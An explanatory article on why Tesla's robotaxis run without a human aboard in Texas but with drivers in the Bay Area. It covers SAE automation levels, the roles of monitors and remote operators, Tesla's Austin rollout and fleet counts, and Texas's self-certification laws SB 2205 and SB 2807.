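# Why Tesla's robotaxis run without a human in Texas but not in California

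## Driver, monitor and automated system: what the terms mean

Tesla, the American electric-car maker, sells rides under its Robotaxi brand in Austin, Texas, and in the San Francisco Bay Area, California. In January 2026 it began carrying passengers in Austin with no employee inside some of the cars, while every car in the Bay Area service kept a human driver. In *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, Bonk (2026) reports that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervision by August.

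People use "self-driving" for a car with no driver in it, a car whose occupants are not driving, and a car that does any part of the driving, so the word does not distinguish Tesla's service in Texas from its service in California. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016, defines more precise terms. SAE International is an association of engineers and cannot make law, but lawmakers borrow its terms. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, a 2025 act on automated vehicles, defines its levels of automation by reference to J3016.

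### Who has to respond

SAE International bases its definitions on the "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of operating a car in traffic. The task includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, recognising what is there, reacting to it, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing a destination. The inclusion of watching the road matters for Tesla because it means a person who never touches the wheel can still be doing part of the driving.

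The levels divide this work between a human and a system. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish them by which of the two must respond when something goes wrong.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Response when the system cannot go on | Where it works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
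| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | A person who takes over on request | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical human could drive |

Suppose a driver is using a Level 2 system such as FSD (Supervised), the driver-assistance product that Tesla sells to car owners, and comes upon a lane that a road crew closed with cones an hour ago. The car may well steer round the cones by itself. It may also drive straight at them without warning, because there are by definition some events that a Level 2 system cannot recognise. The driver has to see the cones, judge whether the car is responding to them, and take over if it isn't.

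In a Level 4 car nobody on board has that job. The system steers round the closure, or it stops and sends a request for advice to a person elsewhere, or it gives up on the trip and parks. The passenger can sleep through all of it. (At Level 3 the system alerts someone in the car, or at a remote station, who then has at least several seconds to take over. That person may look away from the road but may not sleep.)

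SAE International calls a system at Level 3 or above an "automated driving system", meaning hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while engaged. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its engineers built it for, such as certain streets in daylight and dry weather, below a certain speed. A narrow domain does not necessarily mean the technology is weak, since a company may also limit the domain for reasons of revenue or risk. When the car is about to leave the domain, or something in the car fails, a Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. The car might park on the shoulder with its hazard lights flashing, or it might stop in the middle of the lane, so it can meet the Level 4 requirement and still block traffic.

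Some Level 3 systems can pull over by themselves when there is a free shoulder beside them. They are still Level 3, because a Level 4 system must manage without human help every time, even when there is no free shoulder.

### The people in and around the car

Several people may be looking after a robotaxi even when its driver's seat is empty. Whether any of them is driving it depends more on what they do than on where they sit.

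In the simplest case, a driver sits behind the wheel with a Level 2 system engaged, as in Tesla's Bay Area cars. This person performs part of the driving task the whole time, even with their hands in their lap. SAE's public chart, which Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) printed, states that "you are driving" whenever such features are on. *Driving Automation Definitions* says, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

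A safety monitor in the driver's seat does much the same work, but possibly for a different kind of system. A company developing a Level 4 system commonly puts a test driver at the wheel to supervise it and intervene. SAE International distinguishes supervising, which includes responding as needed, from monitoring alone. The test driver therefore performs part of the driving task, and all of it after taking over, although the finished product is not supposed to need a test driver.

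A monitor in the passenger seat is hard to classify because they cannot work the pedals. SAE International nonetheless counts anyone who can operate the car without sitting at its controls, even from inside it, as a "remote driver". Its example is someone in the back seat during automated parking who holds down a button on the key fob, watches the car's path, and lets go to stop the car when a dog gets in the way. By contrast, if a vehicle has no driving controls, someone inside who can stop it with an emergency lever is only a passenger, because nobody has asked them to watch the road.

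Tesla's safety monitors watch the system and can intervene, so their role is much closer to that of the person with the key fob. The parking example concerns a Level 2 feature, so applying it to a robotaxi takes some inference, but these monitors probably do perform part of the driving task from the passenger seat. An employee who rode along only to help customers with the doors would not be performing any of that task.

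For people outside the car, the important distinction is between advising the automated system and driving the car. A remote assistant gives the system information or advice when it meets something it cannot handle. At unannounced roadworks, the assistant might draw a new path on a screen for the system to drive. If there is an object in the lane, the assistant might look through the car's cameras, see that it is an empty bag, and tell the system to proceed. In both cases the system still does all the steering, braking and watching, so the assistant performs no part of the driving task. A remote driver does perform the driving task, by steering or braking the car from a distance in real time.

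Tesla uses its remote staff for both. In February 2026 Senator Ed Markey began investigating remote operators at seven companies, and Tesla answered in a letter of 26 March. Its operators may take direct control of a car only after other interventions have failed. According to TechSpot's *Tesla admits remote humans can sometimes take control*, they can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it no faster than 10 mph. eWeek's *Not So Autonomous* reports that the other six companies, including Waymo and Zoox, told Markey that their remote workers never drive.

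The *Remote Assistance Investigation Report* from Senator Edward J. Markey's office says that the use of such workers raises questions about the true level of autonomy the companies have achieved. Under SAE International's definitions, remote driving can lower a system's level, but advice does not, however often the system needs it. A system that sometimes relies on a remote human to rescue it from a failure is Level 3. If the car first brings itself to a safe stop and a remote driver then moves it, the system is still Level 4. J3016 gives the example of a campus delivery vehicle that parks itself after a fault before a remote driver brings it home. Tesla's 2 mph limit suggests Level 4, since an operator who can take over only at very low speed cannot rescue a fast-moving car. The limit does not quite settle the matter, because a car moving at 2 mph has not stopped.

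Last, a company can send a second car to follow the robotaxi. Under SAE International's definition, a remote driver may be within sight of the vehicle, so an employee in the following car who has to watch the robotaxi and has the means to stop or steer it is a remote driver. An employee who only observes, or who is there to fetch the robotaxi if it breaks down, is not a remote driver, though the two arrangements look the same from the street.

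### How a system gets its level

The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the system to do and what it tells the user to do. The level does not measure how well the car drives. SAE International holds that no practical test or set of tests could conclusively establish a system's level from outside.

Some consequences of these definitions seem odd at first. A Level 3 user who falls asleep is still the person who must take over, even though they are failing in that role. A Level 5 system remains Level 5 if it meets one road it cannot handle. A system its maker intends to be Level 4 is still Level 4 during road tests, even if a test driver supervises every mile. SAE International says it is incorrect to classify such a system as Level 2.

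The level numbers also don't measure how advanced the technology is. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, but their task is much easier than that of a Level 3 system in mixed traffic and bad weather. A Level 2 system could go many thousands of miles between mistakes and still be Level 2, because its maker relies on a driver to catch them.

Two identical Teslas could therefore run much the same software and correctly be classed at different levels, one as Level 2 with a driver in California and the other as Level 4 without one in Texas. (SAE International expressly allows a single vehicle to offer features at several levels.) They would differ in who has to deal with the closed lane. A maker that calls a system Level 4 is claiming that it will cope, or stop safely, with no human there to step in. The label is no evidence of whether the system can do so, but a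 system designed to rely on a person for even occasional rescue does not meet the definition.

SAE International also describes the roles it defines as technical, not legal. Statutes determine who is legally responsible for a crash or for running a red light, and Texas and California have taken different approaches.

### What NHTSA regulates and what the states regulate

American law has long divided responsibility for cars between the federal government, which regulates the vehicle, and the states, which regulate its use. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the federal Department of Transportation, sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, investigates possible defects and orders recalls. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) identifies it as the federal agency with primary responsibility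 for overseeing automated technology in passenger vehicles. The states license drivers, register cars, write and enforce traffic law, and handle insurance and liability. NHTSA (2017) restated this division in written testimony on automated vehicles. States also regulate the carrying of paying passengers, which in California requires a licence from the California Public Utilities Commission.

The split between state regulation of drivers and federal regulation of vehicles worked well when the driver was a person. When software does the driving, a state that assesses the driver's competence is assessing part of the vehicle, which is a federal responsibility. The Department of Transportation anticipated this problem in its 2017 guidance. NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0 Best Practices for State Legislatures*, part of that guidance, "strongly encourages" states to leave the safety design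 and performance of automated driving systems to the department alone. This was only advice, so states could still set their own conditions for using their roads.

NHTSA explains that the United States, unlike many other countries, has no "type approval", in which an authority confirms before sale that a vehicle meets the rules. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can check afterwards. The 2017 guidance also invited companies to publish safety self-assessments for automated systems, but these were voluntary and "not subject to federal approval", a line quoted in Land Line's *Highway agency revamps self-driving car guidelines*.

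Companies also had little to certify about the driving itself. In July 2026 the Trump administration was still developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A car with ordinary controls that meets the existing standards can therefore operate on public roads under an automated driving system without prior federal approval. The same federal rules apply in San Francisco and Austin, so they cannot explain why the Bay Area cars have a driver.

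A company does need federal permission to depart from the vehicle standards. The robotaxi company Zoox petitioned NHTSA and won approval in July 2026, according to *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026). Tesla instead certified its Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, as compliant with all applicable standards. It began commercial rides in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates the number of vehicles at 1,000. The agency will examine, among other things, how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards did not apply to this kind of car.

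## What running without a monitor meant in Austin

Tesla opened its Austin service on 22 June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying a safety monitor, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The cars were Model Ys, an SUV Tesla also sells to families. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reported that for the first two months the monitor sat in the front passenger seat with a finger on a button that would stop the car. Electrek thought this was only slightly less safe than putting the monitor behind the wheel, because the cars kept to slower surface streets.

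On 1 September 2025 Tesla extended the service to highways and moved the monitor to the driver's seat, at least on some trips. There the monitor could steer and brake as well as stop the car, and so had more control than at the launch. In December Musk announced that Tesla was testing cars in Austin with nobody in them, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). Passengers first rode without a monitor in January.

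A change in the software may explain the timing. Hurd (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars*, points to a recent version of FSD that keeps trying to recover from errors that would previously have made it hand control to the driver immediately. A car with nobody at the wheel needs some ability like this. But Hurd describes the software that Tesla sells to owners, and Musk has said that the Austin cars use a more advanced version, so the connection is a guess.

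### What changed on 22 January 2026

On 22 January Musk wrote on X that Tesla had started Robotaxi drives in Austin "with no safety monitor in the car". This meant only that a member of the public who ordered a ride might now get a car with no Tesla employee inside. Texas law allowed this without any prior test by the state.

Most of the fleet still had monitors. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on autonomous driving, wrote that the company was starting with "a few unsupervised vehicles mixed in with the broader robotaxi fleet", and that their share would increase over time. His statement, quoted in *Elon Musk Promised Self-Driving Cars For Years* (Levin, 2026), gives no number.

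Six days later, on Tesla's 28 January earnings call, Musk said the company had 500 robotaxis across Austin and the Bay Area combined, Fortune (2026) reports. Every Bay Area car had a driver and most Austin cars had a monitor, so the figure doesn't show how many cars ran without either. Electrek had already said the Austin programme was much smaller than Musk claimed, based on volunteer tracking by Ethan McKanna, an engineering student at Texas A&M University.

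Musk said on the call that the new rides were "randomly selected paid rides", according to the transcript published as AllMind's *Q4 2025 Tesla Inc Earnings Call*. Fortune noted that it was unclear how many had taken place. In the following months, Electrek reported that Tesla was running only one unmonitored car at a time, in a small part of its Austin service area, so even customers there would have had little chance of getting it. The count was Electrek's and did not come from Tesla or the state. It doesn't necessarily contradict Elluswamy, since a few cars could have taken turns, but it suggests that unmonitored cars' share of the fleet grew very little at first.

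### Following cars and remote operators

Joe Tegtmeyer, who rode in one of the robotaxis and posted video of the launch, filmed two with the monitor's seat empty, each followed closely by a black Tesla. Electrek's *Tesla didn’t remove the Robotaxi ‘safety monitor’* concluded that the company had simply moved its monitors into the second car, where they were "undoubtedly" ready to intervene. Hurd concluded the same from the video.

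The video shows that the cars were there, but not what the people inside them were doing or could do. Tegtmeyer guesses in the recording that Tesla was using the chase car "for validation", meaning to check how the system performed. According to BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City*, nobody had officially confirmed the chase car's purpose.

The purpose of the following car matters because an employee in it counted as a remote driver only if they had to watch the robotaxi and could stop it. Stopping it would have required a remote control, and it isn't known whether the followers had one. If they did, Tesla had moved the monitor to a worse position, where they mostly saw the back of the robotaxi. If they didn't, Tesla had removed the monitor, and the employee behind could help after a crash but could not prevent it.

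Electrek also asks why Tesla would need a second car if the system was ready. A careful company might follow its first rides even if it expected no trouble, and Electrek accepts that the arrangement was a temporary part of testing. Its complaint about the announcement is stronger, because Musk's sentence, though literally true, left out the cars following behind. Tesla's shares rose by as much as 4% that day.

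Tesla seems to have stopped using chase cars about five days after the launch. Musk told investors on 28 January that "as of maybe yesterday or so" the rides had no chase car, and MarketBeat also reports him saying that the service had recently dropped it. That would put the change at about 27 January, though the date is approximate and rests on Tesla's word. Musk was also admitting that at least some of the earlier rides did have a chase car.

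Tesla's unmonitored rides still had remote operators. Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, describes a progression from a person in the car, to a person in a chase car, to occasional remote control. An operator limited to the very low speeds that Tesla described to Senator Markey can free a stuck car but can't do the monitor's most important job, which was to stop a moving car before it hit something. So if Musk's account is right, Tesla had given up that protection on its unmonitored rides by the end of January.

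*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts five interventions by remote operators in federal crash reports and uses them to question whether the system is Level 4. Under SAE International's definitions, that depends on whether the car had already brought itself to a safe stop each time, which the count alone doesn't show.

### From a few cars to most of the fleet

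Tesla expanded the service to other cities before it had finished removing monitors in Austin. In April 2026 it began rides without safety drivers in Dallas and Houston, according to OECD's *Tesla Launches Unsupervised Robotaxi Service in Dallas and Houston* (2026), an entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents. It expanded the unmonitored service in Austin in early June, according to iTech Post's *Tesla Launches Larger Unsupervised Robotaxi Service in Austin as Autonomous Vehicles Grow* (2026). By 20 August, about seven months after the first few cars began running without monitors, the whole Austin fleet appeared to be unsupervised, according to Bonk.

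The change in Dallas was probably also more gradual than the April announcement implied. According to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's Texas fleet, the Model Ys there did not begin running around the clock without a safety monitor in the driver's seat until 11 November. Presumably some of the cars had a monitor for part of the day before then.

By 19 November Tesla was also carrying passengers in Fort Worth, San Antonio and three Florida cities, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. The Bay Area is the only place on Kothari's list where drivers supervise the cars. In early December Tesla extended the Austin service area to the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park.

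Mileage shows the growth better than a list of cities does, though all the figures come from Tesla. On 22 July the company claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. On 3 September it claimed a million, which means it added 620,000 miles in six weeks after taking six months to drive the first 380,000. In the week ending 18 October its cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin alone with no monitor aboard, 30% more than the week before.

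That last figure comes from Lambert (2026), *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had averaged about 406,000 miles a week in Austin, and Musk said the rivalry "was never a real contest". Lambert points out that Musk compared Tesla's latest week with Waymo's average for April to June, because Waymo publishes its figures about three months late. Nationally, Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in that quarter, while Tesla's best week was 558,000. Tesla had caught up or nearly caught up in Austin, but was still far behind elsewhere.

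On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven a total of 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether this included miles with a supervisor on board. Tesla's first robotaxi safety report allows a rough check. It covered 4.99 million km (about 3.1 million miles) up to 18 October, according to DoNews's *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026). If both totals counted only unmonitored miles, Tesla must have averaged about 1.1 million a week between the two dates, roughly double its best week up to mid-October. This is possible at that autumn's growth rates. But the check is weak, because DoNews's summary is machine-written and lists California among the states covered, which would be odd for a count of unmonitored miles.

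### The Cybercab, and how many cars there are

Until September every Tesla robotaxi in public service was a Model Y, which has a driver's seat that a monitor could return to. The Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, has no driver's seat. Tesla was testing it on Austin's roads by the start of July (Curry, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads*) and put it into service there on 3 September. Associated Press' *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026) reported dozens of cars on the streets that day and an invitation-only event in the evening. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* noted that it was unclear how many were available to the public. Dallas became the second city with Cybercabs in November.

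Counts of the fleet vary widely, partly because people count different things. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) has a register of automated vehicles, but Texas lets Tesla keep its own list of cars there (Hale, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, 2026). IT之家 and 车圈内参's *特斯拉将Cybercab纳入Robotaxi运营体系，登记45辆* (2026), a Chinese post on the first Cybercab registrations, both warn that a car on the register may not be carrying passengers yet. Tesla sometimes announces how many cars are in service, as in EcoPortal's *Tesla supera los 300 Cybercabs en Austin* (2026). Volunteers log the cars that riders see and combine the sightings with public data.

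| Date | Cars | What the number covers | Origin of the count | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | About 12 | Austin, all with monitors | Press report | Bloomberg |
| 28 January 2026 | 500 | Austin and the Bay Area, nearly all with a human inside | Tesla (Musk) | Fortune |
| 1 September 2026 | About 314 | Registered in Texas, including 45 Cybercabs | State register | 车圈内参 |
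| 4 September 2026 | 420 | Registered in Texas, including 45 Cybercabs | State register, via Reuters | TechRadar |
| 11 October 2026 | Over 300 | Cybercabs in service in Austin | Tesla | EcoPortal |
| 17 November 2026 | 1,507 | Registered in Texas: 734 Model Ys and 773 Cybercabs | State register | IT之家 |
| Late November 2026 | 1,107 | Cybercabs registered in Texas | State register | Hale |
| Late November 2026 | 518 | Cybercabs that riders had logged | Volunteers | Hale |
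| 2 December 2026 | Over 1,300 | Tesla's robotaxi fleet in all cities | Volunteers (Robotaxi Tracker) | Kothari |

The two September counts include the same 45 Cybercabs but differ by about a hundred Model Ys. Perhaps Tesla registered the extra cars in the few days between the counts, or one of the counts is wrong.

The most useful comparison in the table is between the 1,107 registered Cybercabs and the 518 that riders logged, but it doesn't show that the other 589 were idle. Riders will have missed some cars, and Tesla also registers cars in batches before it needs them. It added 200 Cybercabs on 17 November, two days before news of the Dallas service, and a video from the preceding weekend showed more than 50 of them in a Dallas car park. The number carrying passengers in late November was probably somewhere between the two counts.

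Tesla had 1,507 cars on the Texas register on 17 November and Waymo had 1,321, but for the same reason, this lead is little evidence of how many rides Tesla provides. The figure of 1,300 can't be compared with the register either, because it includes cars outside Texas.

### Musk's forecasts

In January 2025, Musk said that Tesla would launch unsupervised FSD in Austin by June (Fortune, 2025). The service opened in June, but with a monitor in every car. Tesla gave its first rides without a monitor seven months later, and the whole Austin fleet was running without monitors about fourteen months after the June target.

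Musk then said repeatedly during 2025 that unsupervised rides would begin before the end of the year. Tesla was testing empty cars by December, and the rides began on 22 January, three weeks late. His forecast was close for the first ride, but less accurate if "unsupervised rides" means a service that an ordinary customer could expect to use, because there may have been only one such car on the road for some time afterwards.

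His forecasts of scale were much less accurate. In July 2025 he estimated that half the US population might have access to autonomous Tesla rides by the end of the year. When the year ended, Austin was the only city with a Tesla robotaxi service, apart from the Bay Area, where the cars had drivers.

The 500 cars Musk counted in January 2026 probably included far more in the Bay Area than in Austin. Even in early September, the state register listed at most 420 Tesla cars in all of Texas. Musk had once predicted a million Tesla robotaxis by 2020, but volunteers could count about 1,300 by December 2026.

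## Texas law: driverless operation without prior testing

Texas has allowed cars to drive on public roads with nobody inside since 1 September 2017, when *An Act relating to automated motor vehicles*, usually called SB 2205, took effect. The bill passed the Senate 31 to 0 and the House 137 to 1. Because of this act, Tesla did not need anyone's permission to send out cars without a monitor in January 2026.

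The act set five conditions for operating a car with its automated driving system engaged. The car had to:

- be capable of obeying Texas traffic law;
- have a recording device from the manufacturer;
- have an automated driving system that complied with federal law and safety standards;
- have Texas registration and title;
- carry the liability insurance that Texas requires of any car.

According to the House Research Organization's *SB 2205* (2017), a bill analysis for Texas House members, the device may record speed, location, steering and braking, which would help investigators reconstruct a crash.

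Each company judged for itself whether it met these conditions, because the act required no application or test. An owner could identify a car to TxDMV as automated, but didn't have to.

SB 2205 treated the owner of the automated driving system as the car's operator, and so responsible for traffic offences, whether or not the owner was in the car. If a driverless Tesla ran a red light in Austin, Tesla would get the ticket. The law also treated the system itself as licensed, so nobody needed a driving licence. The owner counted as the operator only for traffic and vehicle offences, and other laws determined who paid for injuries.

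The act also barred cities and state agencies from imposing a franchise "or other regulation" on the operation of automated vehicles. As a result, neither Austin nor TxDMV could require a permit or a driving test, or limit the number of cars.

### What the 2025 act added

The Texas Legislature amended these rules in 2025 through SB 2807. The new text began as a separate bill by Senator Robert Nichols and was added to SB 2807 as an amendment, according to TxDOT's *CAV Task Force Meeting Notes* (2025), the record of a state working group on connected and automated vehicles.

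SB 2807 keeps the five conditions and adds a sixth, that the car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition if its automated driving system fails. People who use an automated car privately need nothing more. A company that transports goods or passengers commercially without a human driver also needs authorization from TxDMV. Operating without it is a criminal offence, and each day is a separate offence.

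To apply, a company gives TxDMV its contact details, a description of its vehicles, and a written statement that each vehicle meets the six conditions. On traffic law, the company acknowledges only that the vehicle is *capable* of complying, so a car that runs a red light does not by itself make the statement false. TxDMV's press release, *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026), described the requirement more strongly, as certifying that each vehicle "complies with all applicable Texas traffic and motor vehicle laws", but a press release can't add to the act's requirements.

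The company must also give the Texas Department of Public Safety (DPS), which includes the state police, a plan for emergency services that covers how to reach a fleet support specialist while the car is in operation, how to move and tow the car safely, and how to recognise whether the automated system is engaged. The company certifies to TxDMV that DPS has the plan, but the act does not require DPS to approve it.

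TxDMV "shall approve" an application once it has verified that the application meets the requirements, even if officials doubt that the car drives well. The company doesn't need to have driven any minimum distance, with or without a monitor. The authorization has no fee and no expiry date, according to TxDMV's guide for applicants, *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, but TxDMV can suspend or revoke it.

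The governor's office nonetheless had the draft rules reviewed, because application requirements can keep companies out of a market. In *Proposed Title 43 Texas Administrative Code Sections 220.23, 220.26, and 220.30*, Gunnels (2025) approved the rules and judged that having to sign the written statement was a minimal burden.

| | 2017 act (SB 2205) | 2025 act (SB 2807) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditions on the car | Five | The same five, plus the ability to reach a minimal risk condition |
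| Permission for commercial trips without a human driver | None | TxDMV authorization, with an emergency-responder plan at DPS |
| Operator while the system is engaged | Owner of the system | The system itself, with tickets going to the authorization holder or, if there is none, the car's owner |
| Person who counts as driving | Someone in the car who controls the entire driving task | Someone in the car who controls all or part of the driving task |
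| Regulation by cities | Barred | Barred |
| Regulation by state agencies | Barred | Allowed if it does not discriminate against automated vehicles |

### Why Tesla needed no authorization in January 2026

SB 2807 took effect on 1 September 2025 rather than immediately because only 96 of the 150 members of the Texas House voted for it. Immediate effect required the votes of two-thirds of all members of each house.

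Under section 12(b), nobody had to follow the amended rules on operating automated vehicles until the 90th day after the final regulations took effect. TxDMV's board and the Public Safety Commission, which oversees DPS, both had to write regulations. The last of these took effect on 27 February 2026, so compliance became mandatory on 28 May.

Tesla gave its first rides without a monitor on 22 January, 126 days before Texas began requiring authorization. It could not have obtained authorization then, because TxDMV did not announce that it was accepting applications until 21 April.

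The agencies missed the act's 1 December 2025 deadline for adopting the regulations, but this made no difference to Tesla's launch. Even if the regulations had taken effect that day, the authorization would not have become compulsory until 1 March 2026, more than five weeks after Tesla's first unmonitored rides.

Tesla did need a ride-hailing licence in January. Section 12(b) postponed only the rules on operating automated vehicles, so the act's provisions on ride-hailing and insurance applied from 1 September 2025. They place companies that sell rides in automated cars under the same law as Uber and Lyft, and require the insurance expected of a ride-hailing driver. (They also exempt automated cars from the four-door requirement, an exemption the two-door Cybercab would later need.) Tesla Robotaxi LLC, the company's ride-hailing subsidiary, had its licence by early August 2025, according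 to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Secures Texas Rideshare Permit for Robotaxi Operation* (2025).

Texas had allowed cars to run with nobody inside since 2017, before Tesla got its ride-hailing licence. The licence let Tesla sell the rides. *Texas clears Tesla for statewide robotaxi ride-hailing*, from CBT News, misleadingly describes it as legal permission to operate with or without safety drivers.

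It is less clear whether the five conditions from 2017 still applied in January. SB 2807 had already replaced the text containing them, but section 12(b) postponed the duty to comply with the new text. Read literally, the bill could mean that neither version bound anyone between September and May. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended such a gap, and the more sensible reading is that the 2017 conditions continued until the new ones became binding. The gap would have mattered little anyway, since other laws require every car to be registered and insured and to meet federal standards.

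On the sensible reading of the law, Tesla needed a ride-hailing licence and cars that met the five conditions on 22 January, but nobody had to agree that those cars were ready to run without a monitor.

### Who counts as a human driver

Since 28 May, a company has needed an authorization only if its cars carry goods or passengers "without a human driver". SB 2807 defines a human driver as a person in the automated vehicle who controls all or part of the driving task, which includes monitoring the road.

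A Tesla monitor who sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and can steer or brake at any moment is probably a human driver, in which case the car needs no authorization. The act allows an automated car to operate with the system engaged "regardless of whether a human driver is physically present". That phrase makes sense only if someone can be a human driver while the system is performing the whole driving task, so monitors could qualify even though they control nothing until they take over.

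A monitor in the front passenger seat is harder to classify. In Austin the monitor could stop the car with a button but could not steer it. Since controlling part of the driving task is enough, this monitor probably counts as a human driver too, though someone could argue that a stop button is an emergency device and gives no control over the driving. An employee who rides only to help passengers with the doors is not a human driver, so a car with only that employee aboard needs an authorization.

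The 2017 act defined "human operator" more narrowly, as someone who controls the *entire* driving task, which no monitor does while the system is engaged. This had no practical effect, because the 2017 rules were the same with or without a human operator in the car.

If this reading of SB 2807 is right, a company can carry passengers for years with monitors aboard without applying to TxDMV. It must apply when it removes the last person in the car who could intervene, but none of the six statements covers how often the monitors had to intervene. A company also seems to need no authorization to test empty cars, as Tesla did in December 2025, because an empty car transports neither goods nor passengers.

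Under the act, a human driver must be in the vehicle, so a person who supervises from outside does not count as one. An employee in a following car who can stop the robotaxi by remote control is a remote driver in SAE International's terms, but under Texas law the robotaxi is still operating without a human driver. The same is true of a robotaxi with a remote operator. If the authorization had been compulsory in January, Tesla would have needed it even with chase cars.

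Outside supervision could still affect a car's legal status if the car depended on it. An authorization covers only "automated motor vehicles", which must be capable of operating at Level 4 or 5. A robotaxi that could not deal with its own failures and relied on an employee in the car behind to stop it would have a Level 3 system at most, so it would not qualify. It would also need a licensed driver, because SB 2807 waives the licence requirement only for cars capable of Level 4 or 5. If the company sent the second car purely as a precaution, the robotaxi's status would not change.

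The 2017 act had a similar requirement, although it mentioned only supervision by people inside the car. The legality of Tesla's January rides may therefore have depended on whether the robotaxis could operate without their chase cars, which no Texas agency was responsible for determining.

### What Tesla certified and what TxDMV checked

Tesla received its authorization on 14 May 2026, two weeks before Texas began requiring it, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Texas registry* (2026), a third-party copy of the state's records. The Miami Herald dates the approval to 28 May, when the requirement took effect, perhaps because the state published its database of operators that day.

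Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the database listed 42 Tesla vehicles, all Model Ys, and 577 vehicles from Waymo. About 30 of the Teslas were in Austin and the other 12 were in Dallas and Houston, according to tracking data cited by Quartz (2026). An authorization covers the whole state, so Tesla does not need a new one to enter another Texas city.

By applying, Tesla stated that each of these cars met the six conditions. A company that lists a car is also claiming that the car can operate at Level 4 or 5. That requirement comes from the act's definition of an automated motor vehicle, not from the six conditions.

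CNBC questioned Tesla's claim that cars in its Austin fleet are Level 4, in a report summarised in The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026). Tesla had told regulators that most of its cars have Level 2 systems. It had not disclosed how it came to certify the Austin cars as Level 4, and it did not respond to CNBC's request for comment.

Tesla's two classifications do not necessarily conflict, since J3016 allows similar cars to have different levels. CNBC's stronger point is that Tesla has not published its reasons for them. Federal crash records were also inconclusive. They listed 17 incidents involving the Austin robotaxis between July 2025 and April 2026, all with a human supervisor on board. The cars without monitors may have driven well, or they may have driven too little to have many crashes.

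TxDMV's job was to check that Tesla's application was complete. Neither the act nor the department's guide provides for a test drive, an inspection of the cars or a review of driving data before approval. TxDMV could confirm that Tesla had submitted its emergency plan from Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which lists plans for "Tesla Robotaxi" and 15 other companies.

After approval, a company can add cars to its list through an online account. By 1 September, Tesla's list included 45 Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla had added them under its authorization of 14 May, apparently without a new application.

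Texas relies on Tesla's statement to TxDMV that the Cybercab's automated driving system complies with federal law, including the vehicle safety standards. The car's compliance with those standards also rested on Tesla's own certification, which NHTSA had not yet begun to audit when Texas accepted the Cybercab.

### The case for self-certification

In 2017 supporters of SB 2205 argued that it would give companies the certainty they needed to develop automated cars in Texas without onerous requirements. Supporters also thought companies had a strong incentive to exceed the minimum standards because they needed the public's trust. Representatives of General Motors and Waymo testified in favour of the bill, and no witness testified against it. None of the opponents whose arguments the House Research Organization summarised asked for tests. Some thought that even the five conditions might hold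 the technology back and that Texas should leave regulation to the market as far as possible.

Self-certification also leaves responsibility with the company, which knows far more about its system than a state motor vehicle department does. The company pays the traffic fines, has to carry insurance, and cannot defend itself after a crash by saying that the state tested and passed the car. This gives a company with a lot to lose good reason to be careful. The incentive is weaker for a company with few assets or one willing to take large risks to get ahead of a rival, and liability compensates people only after they have been injured.

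In 2017, some critics warned that a small company with few assets might fit automated equipment to existing cars and then be unable to pay for the damage it caused, so they wanted higher insurance limits. Supporters replied that an automated car could do no more damage than a human driver. SB 2807 partly addresses the critics' concern by requiring ride-hailing insurance for automated cars that carry paying passengers, but it does not raise the minimum for every automated car.

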